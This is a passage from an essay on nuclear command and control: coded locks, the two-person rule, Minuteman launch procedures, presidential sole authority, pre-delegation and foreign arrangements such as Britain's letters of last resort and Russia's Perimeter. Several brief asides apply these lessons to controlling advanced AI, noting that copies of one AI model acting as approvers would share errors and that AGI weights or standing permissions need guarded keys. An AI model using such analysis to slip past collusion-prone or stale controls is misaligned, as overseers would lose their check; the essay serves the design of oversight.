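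Designers aim for less than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear detonation in an accident. A single strong link has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, so they use two. The first closes in response to a signal that shows a person intends to use the weapon. The second responds to the motion of a real flight, such as a missile's acceleration followed by free fall. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Designers give each link a different signal because a shared signal could defeat both at once.

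The signal for a strong link is usually not secret, but it has to be one that an accident won't imitate. A PAL code has to be one that a person can't discover. A bomb with excellent strong links and no PAL would probably survive a plane crash without a nuclear explosion, but it would still work for any rogue crew that knew the procedure. Better switches were therefore the urgent need after the Goldsboro crash, while the weapons on the German runway urgently needed a lock.

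### Codes that might not arrive

General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Joint Committee in September 1962 that PALs were useful where foreigners might get hold of a weapon. He was much less keen on locking weapons that only Americans held. If a nuclear explosion destroyed a headquarters or cut its communications, American troops might be unable to use their own weapons. "We can be disarmed in effect," he said. Holifield shared the concern. His group had found that one base's link to NATO's commander in Paris depended on commercial and local telephone lines.

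Officials had already met both sides of this always/never dilemma. In 1961, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, a task force under General Earle Partridge recommended steps to stop anyone seizing the weapons assigned to allied forces, and thought that permissive action links would help. It also feared that NATO's communications were so vulnerable that an enemy might destroy the weapons before anyone could authorise their use.

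Wiesner answered that commanders could keep the codes at whatever level they liked. If a crisis required it, they could give the combination to the American custodian beside the weapon, who would then be as ready to act as before. He also pointed out that any control system needs a way to send an order to fire, and the code could be sent the same way. Both points are fair, but the first is also a concession, because a lock whose combination is kept next to the weapon protects against outsiders but does little to restrain the custodian.

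Some of the resistance was political. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, writes that senior generals disliked Kennedy, thought him too young and too liberal, and took the order as a sign that he distrusted them. Bellovin thinks they misread the order, which was mainly about unreliable host countries and bases that the Soviet bloc might overrun. In 2004 Bellovin went further, writing that PALs had "nothing to do with our own launch officers". That is too strong for the weapons in Europe, because Wiesner's list of purposes included preventing unauthorised use by American forces. Bellovin also mentions the risk that a desperate junior officer might fire.

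The military came to accept PALs partly because the locks gave it more freedom in where to put its weapons. NATO wanted nuclear weapons close to the West German border, where they could stop a tank attack but where Soviet troops might capture them within hours. Commanders could spread locked weapons more widely, which made them harder to destroy in one attack, without giving every forward unit the ability to start a nuclear war. The locks therefore helped keep weapons available for use ("always") as well as preventing unauthorized use ("never"), provided that the codes reached the units holding them.

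### Submarines and the British exception

The US Navy had the best case for doing without PALs. A missile submarine at sea is hard to capture, carries no foreign crew and may be difficult to reach by radio. If its missiles needed a code from shore, an enemy might disarm it by cutting off communications. For decades, the Navy therefore relied on a procedure that involved several keys and much of the crew. Since about 1997, the crew has also needed a combination, sent with the launch order, to open a safe that holds one of the keys. This safeguard is often called a PAL, but it controls the launch of the missile rather than the arming of the warhead.

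Britain relied on its officers for longer. In the 1960s Solly Zuckerman, the government's chief scientific adviser, recommended PALs for British weapons. The Royal Navy objected that it was insulting to suggest that senior officers might defy their orders. The BBC reported in 2007 that the Royal Air Force had armed its last nuclear bombs, retired in 1998, with a key like that of a bicycle lock. British missile submarines still do not need a code from the prime minister to fire. The usual defence is that Britain has so few submarines at sea, often only one, that they must be able to fire even after a surprise attack on London. That is a good reason to accept some risk of an unauthorised launch, but the Navy had claimed there was no such risk.

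### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

The best-known story about these locks concerns Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Bruce Blair (2004) described a conversation with Robert McNamara, who had been defence secretary when the missiles entered service. McNamara said he had personally made sure they had special locks. Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, told him that SAC, which ran the missiles, had set the locks to eight zeros and that every crew knew it. Crews even had to check, as part of their launch checklist, that nobody had dialled in another number. McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

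The Air Force denied the story. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), when the House Armed Services Committee asked about it, the military replied that no code of eight zeros had ever been used to enable a Minuteman missile. Commonplace Facts (2020) adds that the reply described enabling the missile and then commanding it to launch as separate steps, with codes that were not stored in the launch centres.

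Blair (2015) answered by citing Air Force manuals. In the 1973 edition, eight dials on the enable panel in the launch control centre (LCC) were normally set to 00000000. A crew member unlocked the missiles by turning a switch on the same panel, and the checklist had no step for entering a code. Strategic Air Command (SAC) replaced the panels in 1977, and the March 1978 edition included a step for inserting an unlock code before turning the switch. Blair also quoted SAC's official history for 1977, which describes a plan to remove "the launch enable code from the LCC" and send it with the launch order instead.

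That last document is hard to reconcile with the impression the Air Force gave Congress. If SAC had to remove the code from the launch centres in 1977, the crews must have had it until then. The denial might still be true in a narrow sense. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the equipment that sent the enable command. The zeros may have been only the dial setting at which the panel released a code it already held. Either way, before 1977 the lock did not stop a crew that wanted to launch, although the crew still had to follow the other launch procedures.

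The reason for the change is less clear. In 1977 Blair had published an article about the risk that terrorists might seize a launch centre, and Bellovin gives him credit for the new codes. According to SAC's history, SAC wanted to save money by using fewer crews, which meant letting one of the two officers sleep on duty, and it needed a technical barrier to make up for having only one officer awake. Both may have played a part.

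As Bellovin pointed out, the Minuteman lock was not strictly a PAL, because it controlled the missile's launch system and was not inside the warhead. Kennedy's 1962 order did not cover it either. The episode is therefore poor evidence that PALs failed, but much better evidence that a defence secretary can order a lock and wrongly believe for forty years that it works because nobody checked who knew the combination.

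### Who holds the codes

A PAL moves the power to use a weapon from the person holding it to the people holding the code. For the United States in the 1960s this was usually an improvement, because a few headquarters were easier to watch than hundreds of scattered units. But the headquarters had to be trustworthy. Bellovin notes that the coded switches on American missiles were meant to constrain launch crews, and that senior officers had access to the codes.

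Military headquarters, not the president, hold the codes that unlock PALs, and they keep them in more than one place. The codes that travel with the president prove who is giving the order. In principle, a headquarters could therefore unlock weapons without a presidential order, and a mixture of procedure, separate authentication and obedience prevents this. Cotter explained that control suffers if too many people have the codes, but an enemy can destroy them all if they are kept in too few places. He wrote that the planners gave high priority to surviving an attack. A state that encrypted an AGI's weights would have to make a similar choice about who holds its keys and where.

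The protection also ends once someone enters the code. Crews of B-1 bombers on nuclear alert took off with the PALs in their bombs already unlocked, so a second coded device on the aircraft had to prevent them from dropping the bombs without an order. In War on the Rocks in 2020, Blair and two colleagues argued that American safeguards concentrate on the period before the president authorises any use. They thought the danger of an unauthorised launch would be worse after a first limited strike, when leaders would most need to keep the war from growing.

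When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory but could not fire the weapons, because Russia controlled the codes and the command system. With enough time, Ukraine's engineers might have found a way around the locks on the weapons. Ukraine agreed to give them up in 1994.

After 2001, American officials considered offering Pakistan PAL technology to protect its arsenal, but decided that the law did not allow it. Pakistani officials also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let the United States turn their weapons off.

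## What does the two-person rule prevent, and why does it stop below the president?

A coded lock does little to stop people who have the code, so the United States guards against them with the two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or the parts most important to its use. The rule applies to mechanics, couriers and the officers who launch missiles, but not to the president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement.

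### What the rule requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. Both must know enough to notice when the other does something incorrect or unauthorised.

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) required units to mark out "no-lone zones", where nobody could work alone. Anyone who saw a wrong act had to stop it at once and then report it. A violation occurred as soon as a lone person had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if that person did nothing. The guard who controlled entry to a zone could not serve as the second person for someone inside it.

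One provision barred pilots with only interim clearance from flying a single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons. That implies a fully cleared pilot could fly one alone. In such an aircraft, the safeguards against misuse are the locks on the bomb and the pilot's own reliability.

The U.S. Air Force also splits up the knowledge needed to launch a weapon. Its *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) bar any individual or courier team from having access to a combination of codes and coding devices that reveals how to enable or launch one. Pairs of officers inspect the tamper-evident seals on the launch equipment at every crew change. Commanders may depart from many of the rules in an emergency, but nobody may fire a weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

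### How a launch order works

Minuteman III missiles stand in underground silos, in squadrons of fifty. Each squadron has five launch control centres, and two officers are on duty in each. An order to launch passes through four steps:

1. The coded order arrives, and both officers check that it is authentic.
2. The crew enables the missiles, which makes them ready to accept a launch command. An officer quoted by Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article, compares this to cocking a pistol.
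3. The two officers turn their launch switches together. In the Cold War centre that the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes, the two key switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not reach both. Crews now turn a key and three other switches at the same moment.
4. This sends one "launch vote" to the missiles. A second vote has to come from another launch centre or from an airborne command post.

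The officer who made the pistol comparison told Wiese that "one crew can't launch by themselves," but the written rules suggest that one crew can if no other centre cancels the launch in time. The U.S. Air Force sets a "one-vote timer" to at least 30 minutes so that other centres can notice a single launch command and cancel it. They would need to cancel it only if it took effect when the timer ran out, so a second crew's consent seems to be required only for a faster launch.

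This arrangement makes sense as an answer to the always/never dilemma. If an attack destroyed four of the five centres, the last crew could still carry out a valid order. In peacetime the other four crews have half an hour to stop a rogue one. Several centres can also vote together to override one that tries to block an authorised launch.

The safeguard fails if no other centre is working. When only one centre can monitor a squadron's missiles and cancel a launch, the Air Force normally removes that centre's ability to launch. The crew keeps a panel coded only to stop a launch, and the panels with launch codes stay at the main base. In a serious enough crisis, officers may bring those panels to the centre, but then two full crews must serve there and both must authenticate any order. Crews already at an advanced state of readiness may keep their launch codes for a time, so the restriction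 is weaker in a crisis than in peacetime.

### Removing unreliable people

Two people make a useful check only if both are fit for the job. The military has screened them since the early 1960s through its Personnel Reliability Program. Before certifying anyone, a commander needs a security investigation, a review of personnel and medical records, and an interview. Supervisors then monitor the person throughout the posting.

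In 1988 the program covered 82,736 people, according to the Department of Defense and Department of Energy's *Nuclear Weapons Surety* (1989). Commanders permanently removed 2,294 of them that year, or about 2.8 per cent, down from nearly 5 per cent in 1982. Drug and alcohol abuse accounted for nearly 17 per cent of removals, and physical conditions or patterns of behaviour that commanders thought incompatible with nuclear work accounted for more than 65 per cent. The two departments credited drug testing and better recruits for the decline.

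These figures show that the program removed people regularly, but they are a poor measure of how many might have misused a weapon. People removed for illness may pose no such danger, and others who do may hide it. The program had shrunk to 10,603 people by the end of 2016, according to *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. A separate scheme covered 36,464 members of the Air Force's security forces. The grounds for removal include criminal conduct, unpaid debts and unexplained wealth.

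Screening addresses both halves of the dilemma. Wiese reports that it is meant to exclude both people who might launch without an order and people who might not turn their keys when ordered to.

### One person, two of two, or two of three

To see what a second person adds, suppose each person acts wrongly with probability 0.001 and fails to carry out a valid order with probability 0.01. Both numbers are invented. US Strategic Command estimates how likely crews are to receive a valid order and act on it, but the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* points out that the command leaves this estimate out of its weapon reliability calculations, so the overall chance of success is unknown.

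With one person in charge, the chance of wrongful use is 0.1 per cent and the chance of failure is 1 per cent.

If two people must agree, wrongful use requires two wrongful acts, so the chance of a "never" failure falls from one in a thousand to one in a million (0.001 × 0.001). But either person can now block a valid order, so the chance of an "always" failure rises from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent (1 − 0.99²).

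Now suppose that any two out of three people are enough. Wrongful use requires at least two of them to act wrongly:

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003, or 0.0003 per cent.

A valid order fails only if at least two of the three fail:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03 per cent.

Requiring two of three people to agree is therefore much better on both counts than relying on one person. The third person makes up for the reliability lost by requiring agreement.

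The Minuteman system uses the same idea on a larger scale. Both officers in a centre must act, which is strict and somewhat unreliable, but any two of the squadron's five centres are enough. On paper, the designers resolved the dilemma by having more crews than they needed. If each crew failed 2 per cent of the time, independently of the others, four or more of the five would fail together less than once in a million orders.

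### When people make the same mistake

All of this depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that a tenth of each person's errors come from a cause that affects everyone at once, such as a mistake in the training they all received. The results change a great deal:

| Rule | Wrongful use, independent errors | Failure, independent errors | Wrongful use, one-tenth shared | Failure, one-tenth shared |
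|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Two of two | 0.0001% | 2% | 0.01% | 1.9% |
| Two of three | 0.0003% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.12% |

With the shared cause included, requiring a second person cuts the chance of wrongful use by a factor of ten instead of a thousand. Adding more people would hardly help, because the shared cause alone produces a 0.01 per cent chance of wrongful use. If every error were shared, all three rules would perform the same as one person deciding alone. Several copies of one AI model acting as separate approvers might share nearly all their errors.

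Collusion can be worse than that. Suppose each person still has a 0.001 chance of wanting to act wrongly, but can talk any given colleague into it half the time. With two people, either could be the instigator, so the chance of wrongful use is about 2 × 0.001 × 0.5, or 0.1 per cent, the same as with one person. With three people, any of them could be the instigator and would need to persuade only one of two colleagues, so the chance rises to about 0.22 per cent, more than twice the risk with one person.

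Missile crews have broken rules together. *Leaving the door open to more scrutiny*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that in 2013 two launch crews deliberately left the blast door of their centre open while one officer slept, although the rules allow one officer to sleep only when the door is secured. The Air Force punished both members of each crew.

A larger case came to light in January 2014 at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Air Force Global Strike Command reported that an officer had sent the answers to a monthly test to 16 others, and that 17 more admitted at least knowing about it. None of them had told their leaders. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *92 missileers implicated in cheating scandal* reports that by the end of the month the Air Force had suspended 92 officers from launch duty, almost half of the base's launch force. The Air Force suspected about 40 of them of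 cheating and thought the rest had probably known. *Air Force Relieves, Disciplines Officers in Cheating Scandal* (2014) reports that it eventually relieved nine officers of their posts, let a commander retire and planned to discipline 91 others.

Officers who tolerated cheating on a test might well stop a colleague from launching a missile without orders, which is far more serious. But the two-person rule relies on people to stop and report their colleagues, and dozens of officers had not reported colleagues who cheated. Congress's auditors had seen this weakness much earlier. In the 1992 letter *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program*, the GAO wanted more emphasis on reporting by peers.

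The two-person rule gives no protection against a bad order from a superior whom both people obey. All ten officers in a squadron's five centres obey the same orders. If someone at headquarters sent them a properly coded order that nobody had authorised, they could all authenticate it and turn their keys without breaking any procedure. The same is true of a disastrous order from the president.

### Sole authority

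Before ordering an attack, the president would normally confer with the defence secretary, senior officers and other advisers if there is time. An officer at the Pentagon's command centre reads out a challenge code, and the president answers from a card he carries. The command centre then sends the order and the unlock codes to the crews. The defence secretary does not have to confirm the order, and neither Congress nor the vice president has a vote.

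Advisers can still argue against a launch order, and officers have a duty to refuse one that is plainly illegal, as General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told a Senate committee in 2017. When a senator asked what would happen after a refusal, Kehler said he did not know exactly. Another witness, the former Pentagon official Brian McKeon, said the president could replace a defence secretary or commander who resisted. The vice president and a majority of the cabinet can suspend a president's powers under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, but a launch could be over before they met.

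The two-person rule stops below the president because it was designed to catch disobedience. Two launch officers check what they are about to do against their superior's order. The president has no superior, so a second person at that level would have no order to check against and would have to judge whether the attack was a good idea. That judgement requires political authority as well as technical knowledge. Presidents since Truman have wanted to keep it away from generals, and Congress has never given it to anyone else.

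Major Harold Hering questioned this gap in late 1973. He was an Air Force officer with more than twenty years of service, and while training to launch Minuteman missiles he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and began to discharge him. At a board of inquiry, its representatives argued that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering disagreed, but he lost his case and had to leave the service.

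The Air Force held this view because an officer underground cannot judge a president's state of mind, and a force whose crews each decided for themselves might not fire after a real attack. But if crews must trust that someone higher up has checked the president's decision, it matters that no one higher up is required to check it.

The next year the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, apparently tried to supply the missing check. According to accounts that Davis cites, Schlesinger grew so worried about President Nixon's stability that he told the military to ignore White House orders, particularly on nuclear arms, unless he or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, had cleared them. He reportedly confirmed this years later, but in an oral history interview he said he had only wanted to protect the chain of command from "hotheaded free-lancers" in the White House.

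Davis reconciles the two versions by suggesting that Schlesinger may have expected any dangerous order to come through an aide. He could lawfully have insisted that such an order go through proper channels. If Nixon had given the order himself, Schlesinger would have had no legal power to stop it, and the officers who received it would have had to choose whether to obey Nixon or Schlesinger.

### Should someone else have to agree?

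Defenders of sole authority argue first that a president may have very little time to decide. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional time for confirming an attack and choosing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes, and warns that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could leave less than ten. Finding and persuading a second official would use some of that time. Defenders also argue that when one elected person makes the decision, voters know whom to blame and officers know whose order counts. Finally, an enemy that knew two people had to agree might hope one would refuse, or might try to kill one. China also reserves the decision for a single leader.

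Part of this case is that a valid order is more likely to fail when two people must both agree to it. With the same invented numbers, a veto for the defence secretary would roughly double the chance of failure, from 1 to 2 per cent. A better design would avoid most of that increase by requiring the president to get the agreement of either one of two other people. The chance of failure would then be about 1.01 per cent, almost the same as for the president alone, while the chance of wrongful use would fall from 0.1 to 0.0002 per cent. This ignores the time needed to reach them and assumes that they judge independently. The president appoints the defence secretary and can dismiss them, so the secretary may repeat the president's errors. Congressional leaders would be more independent, though probably harder to reach quickly.

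Speed is also a weak argument for letting the president decide alone when the United States would be using nuclear weapons first, because the president usually has time to consult someone. Davis quotes Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, who described the present system as "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debate. Davis proposes that first use should require the assent of an independent authority, such as congressional leaders or the defence secretary, unless Congress has already agreed. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two Columbia University scholars, suggested in 2018 that two presidential appointees should certify a first-use order, the defence secretary that it was valid and the attorney general that it was legal.

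Members of Congress have tried to go further. In 2016 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, which would forbid a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. They have reintroduced it in later Congresses, most recently in 2025. A 2019 bill from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Adam Smith would make it American policy never to use nuclear weapons first. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and any version still pending will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Opponents argue that such limits would worry allies who rely on American protection and intrude on the president's powers as commander-in-chief.

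The Markey-Lieu bill would not prevent a launch on a false warning, even if Congress passed it. The bill defines a first strike as one the president orders without determining that an enemy has already launched, so a president who wrongly believed missiles were on the way would count as retaliating and would not need anyone's consent.

Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, addresses that danger. The president could make a disastrous mistake either by firing at a false alarm or by failing to answer a real attack. Winnefeld, a retired admiral, would let the president order a response that begins a few hours later. If the warning proved false, the president could cancel the order. If the attack was real and killed the president, the forces would still carry it out. The president would still decide alone, but would no longer have to be certain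 within minutes.

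## Who can order nuclear use if the president cannot be reached?

Even a delayed response requires the president to live long enough to order it. An enemy attempting decapitation would try to strike before the president can give that order. In 1978 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, said that a president in Washington facing an approaching attack could command the forces until the attack killed him, or try to escape and survive, "but not both".

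A government can prepare for the loss of its president by having a successor ready, passing command down the military chain, or giving commanders their orders in advance.

### Successors, deputies and advance orders

In the United States, under the Constitution and the Presidential Succession Act of 1947, the presidency passes to the vice president, then the speaker of the House of Representatives, the president pro tempore of the Senate, and the cabinet secretaries in the order Congress created their departments. This keeps the decision to use nuclear weapons in civilian hands. But most of these successors work in Washington, where one attack could kill many of them, and Feaver and Geers doubt that more than a handful would be ready to manage a nuclear war. Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, said in 1981 that, apart from the secretaries of state and defence, the successors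 were "almost completely unacquainted" with nuclear command.

Under devolution, military command passes from the president to the defence secretary, then to the highest-ranking surviving officer, and so on down. These people know the war plans and have the radios. Feaver and Geers doubt that civilian leaders would ever agree to hand over so much power automatically, or that the Supreme Court would allow it. They also raise a practical problem they call "multiple presidents". If contact with a senior official came back and then failed again, two people might each believe they were in command.

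Officials sometimes confused the two systems. When President Johnson reviewed the emergency arrangements in March 1964, the country had no vice president, because Johnson had left that office to replace Kennedy. The speaker of the House was next in line by law. But according to an aide's notes of the meeting, the power would pass to Robert McNamara, the defence secretary (Burr, 2012, *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*).

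Under pre-delegation, the president decides in advance which commanders may use nuclear weapons and in what circumstances. Feaver and Geers think this has a much stronger legal basis than devolution, because the commander carries out a lawful president's instruction rather than inheriting the presidency or any of its general powers. The instruction takes the place of the order the president would presumably have given if he could have been reached. The president can make the permission as narrow as he likes and take back control once communications return. One legal weakness is that presidents never published their nuclear delegations in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, as they are supposed to do when they delegate authority.

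Pre-delegation also has to work when all contact with the capital is lost, so the commander must already have whatever he needs to unlock the weapons and send a genuine order. Feaver and Geers point out that he could then make an unauthorised attack look authorised to everyone below him, so neither permissive action links nor the two-person rule would stop him.

Unlike the two-person rule, giving several commanders this power raises the risk of wrongful use, because any one of them can act alone. Suppose there are seven, each with the same invented 0.001 chance of acting wrongly as the crew members in the earlier example. The chance that at least one acts wrongly is 1 − 0.999⁷, or about 0.7 per cent, roughly seven times the risk with one person. But an enemy would have to kill or silence all seven, as well as the president, to prevent a nuclear order.

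### Eisenhower's instructions

President Eisenhower began with air defence. In April 1956, according to *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, he approved the use of nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft under specified conditions. This was the easiest case to justify because air-defence crews had little time to act and their warheads would explode mainly over the United States and Canada, where a mistake was less likely to start a war than over Soviet territory.

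On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much broader authorisation, and officials spent more than two years turning it into instructions for commanders. He reviewed the drafts closely. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes a June 1958 meeting at which he said that giving authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", although he accepted that a fast response might require more delegation. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, expected the instructions to leak. He feared that allied governments would then restrict the use of American weapons on their territory or try to expel American forces. Eisenhower responded by limiting the instructions to six or seven top commanders, each of whom would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody.

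In November 1959 Eisenhower told Thomas Gates, the deputy defence secretary, that he could not overemphasise the need for "the utmost discretion and understanding" in using this authority. Eisenhower had written parts of the documents himself, and he wanted Gates to brief the commanders so that they would all interpret the documents the same way.

The version for the Strategic Air Command survives, heavily redacted, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. It allowed "Authorizing Commanders" to use nuclear weapons when there was clearly no time for a decision by the president or whoever was empowered to act for him. Each commander had to make sure that he did not assume this authority "through accident or misinformation", and he held it only until he could communicate with the president or a successor. Before retaliating for a nuclear attack on the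 United States, he needed confirmation through approved procedures that the attack had occurred.

The clearest public account of what commanders could do is the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964), which McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote for President Johnson. It covers updated plans that Johnson approved in March 1964 and considered "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

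| Emergency | Duty to contact the president | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States by air or through space | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Attacking forces in the air |
| Imminent missile attack on the United States from the sea | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the United States that calls for retaliation | Every effort | The Soviet Union |
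| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | Every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

Only the third case is mainly about decapitation. The fourth could apply even while the president was unharmed in the White House, if a general in Germany was about to lose his army and couldn't wait for an answer. The assault could also be conventional. Burr points out that if Soviet-bloc troops had overwhelmed American forces in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the American commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

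Feaver and Geers write that up to seven commanders, each a three- or four-star officer, had authority to launch nuclear weapons at some time between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. Eisenhower was confident that they would follow their instructions, but there was some reason to doubt it. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, then head of the Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet bombers gathering for an attack he would destroy them before they took off, which none of the four cases in Bundy's summary permits.

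Eisenhower also objected to commanders passing the authority further down without his specific approval, as the National Security Archive found in a December 1958 record. Daniel Ellsberg, a defence analyst who studied the Pacific forces, later wrote that their commander, Admiral Harry Felt, had done so anyway. According to Ellsberg, communications between Washington and Felt's headquarters in Hawaii, and between Hawaii and the western Pacific, failed for part of every day. A radio failure alone did not permit anyone to fire, because the instructions also required an attack, but a false report of an attack during an outage might have been enough.

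### Furtherance

Bundy had warned Kennedy in January 1961 that, under the instructions, a subordinate facing a large Russian military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he could not reach the president. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reproduces the passage. Kennedy left the instructions in force, including during the Cuban Missile Crisis. In January 1963 McNamara told colleagues that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide how to respond. But in 1964 he recommended that Johnson approve an updated version of the instructions.

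During the 1964 election campaign, Johnson publicly denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record.

By then the instructions had a code name, Furtherance. Clark Clifford, who replaced McNamara, proposed three changes at a White House meeting on 14 October 1968, recorded in *Notes of the Meeting* (1968):

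- The existing orders required a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States was attacked. Commanders would now be able to strike only one of them, and to limit the response, because the attack might be an accident.
- They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The existing plan called for a nuclear response.
- They would have two documents instead of one. The second listed American agreements with other governments about nuclear weapons.

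Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said of the old arrangement, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed to the changes, and Johnson approved them the next day.

These notes are hard to reconcile with Bundy's summary. In 1964 Bundy had told Johnson that the retaliation would be against the Soviet Union, and did not mention China. He may have left China out, or he may not have known that the war plan included it. The notes are too brief to establish Burr's conclusion that even a conventional attack would have led to a full nuclear response against both countries, and Bundy had described a much more limited reply to an assault on forces abroad. Still, Johnson's advisers all believed that, for years, a commander who obeyed his orders exactly might have attacked China for something the Soviet Union did.

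Pre-delegating nuclear authority is risky even when every commander is loyal, because the president makes the decision years before the emergency and it stays in force while circumstances change. Officials could similarly leave an AGI with an outdated standing permission.

The 1968 revision also explained how authority would pass to someone else if one of the main commanders was unavailable. This closed a gap that an enemy could have exploited, but it also meant more people could gain the power to order an attack.

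### What is still secret

Feaver and Geers write that in 1976 the United States "reportedly planned to revoke" some or all of the pre-delegation arrangements, but later evidence suggests that it did not revoke them all. Bruce Blair's research indicated that pre-delegation lasted until at least the late 1980s. Blair later said that President Clinton and his defence secretary had quietly cut it back in about 1993 without collecting the codes that military commands held. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported in 1998 that some elements still existed, according to unnamed sources, and that the White House would not comment.

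The public does not know whether any American commander has such authority today. It is also unclear whether Nixon changed the instructions that Johnson left him. Burr raises the possibility that plans to protect the president's legal successors have replaced pre-delegation. When the government released Eisenhower's instructions in 2001, it kept parts of them secret, apparently because a Defense Department official objected that some of the text related to current war plans.

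This secrecy can weaken deterrence, because an enemy will be deterred from attacking the leadership only if he suspects that someone else can retaliate. But if he knows exactly who that is and what they need to retaliate, he can plan to attack them too.

### How other countries prepare for the loss of their leaders

The outline of Britain's procedure is public, but the prime minister's instructions are secret. The UK government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent* states that only the prime minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons. Each new prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" to the commanders of the missile submarines. According to Wikipedia's *Letters of last resort*, the head of the armed forces first explains what damage a Trident missile could do. Officials destroy the previous prime minister's letters unopened. If a nuclear strike killed both the prime minister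 and a designated alternate, a submarine commander on patrol would make a series of checks before opening the letter.

When Andy Burnham became British prime minister on 20 July 2026, he had to write four letters to submarine commanders, according to *Какие письма пишут британские премьеры при вступлении в должность* (2026), an article in the Russian state newspaper Российская газета. Experts think a letter may tell the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, or to put the submarine under an ally's command. A prime minister can therefore publicly threaten retaliation while secretly forbidding it. The commander doesn't know in peacetime what the letter contains, whereas the American commanders had already read their instructions.

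British submarines can fire without a code from London, so the letter gives the commander an order but no new ability to launch. This puts Britain near the delegative end of the scale by Arceneaux's criteria, even though the prime minister keeps the legal authority.

The Soviet Union relied partly on machines. Its leaders feared that accurate missiles from American submarines could destroy Moscow within minutes, and in January 1985 it brought into service a system called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand. Valery Yarynich, who helped develop it, described how it worked:

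1. A senior official switched it on during a crisis.
2. Sensors looked for shocks, radiation and changes in air pressure that would indicate a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If they found one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the military's General Staff. If it could, and no further signs of attack followed for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, it shut down.
4. If the link was dead, authority to launch passed to the officers on duty in a deep bunker. They could fire special rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles as they flew over the country.

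Former Soviet officials have disagreed about whether Perimeter could launch without a human decision. One said in 1992 that it would launch everything automatically, while another said that the leadership had rejected an automatic trigger as too dangerous. In more recent accounts, the launch generally depends on people in the bunker. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still in operation.

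Yarynich thought Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true. Winnefeld's delayed response relies on the same reasoning. Perimeter's weakness is that a few junior officers in a bunker might have to decide whether to launch, knowing little except that the sensors had detected explosions and that they could not reach Moscow.

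Perimeter normally stays off until a crisis, which fits Russia's place in the middle of Arceneaux's scale. In peacetime, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff must act together to order nuclear use, and coded locks protect the weapons. Early in a crisis, Russia would probably remove the locks and move the warheads for its shorter-range weapons out of central storage. Many of its long-range missiles already carry their warheads.

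Pakistan seems to belong in the middle too. It developed its own coded locks, but Arceneaux notes that its forces may be able to bypass them in a crisis. Pakistan is prepared to use nuclear weapons first against India's larger army, so it has to worry about losing its leaders and about losing weapons on the battlefield. If the weapons could be unlocked only with a code from the capital, its forces might be unable to use them in either case.

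China, at the assertive end, has a slower solution in which its central command can send teams to deliver launch orders in person if communications fail. A submarine at sea would be hard to reach this way, so China may have had to make another arrangement for its naval missiles.

### Does early delegation make war more likely?

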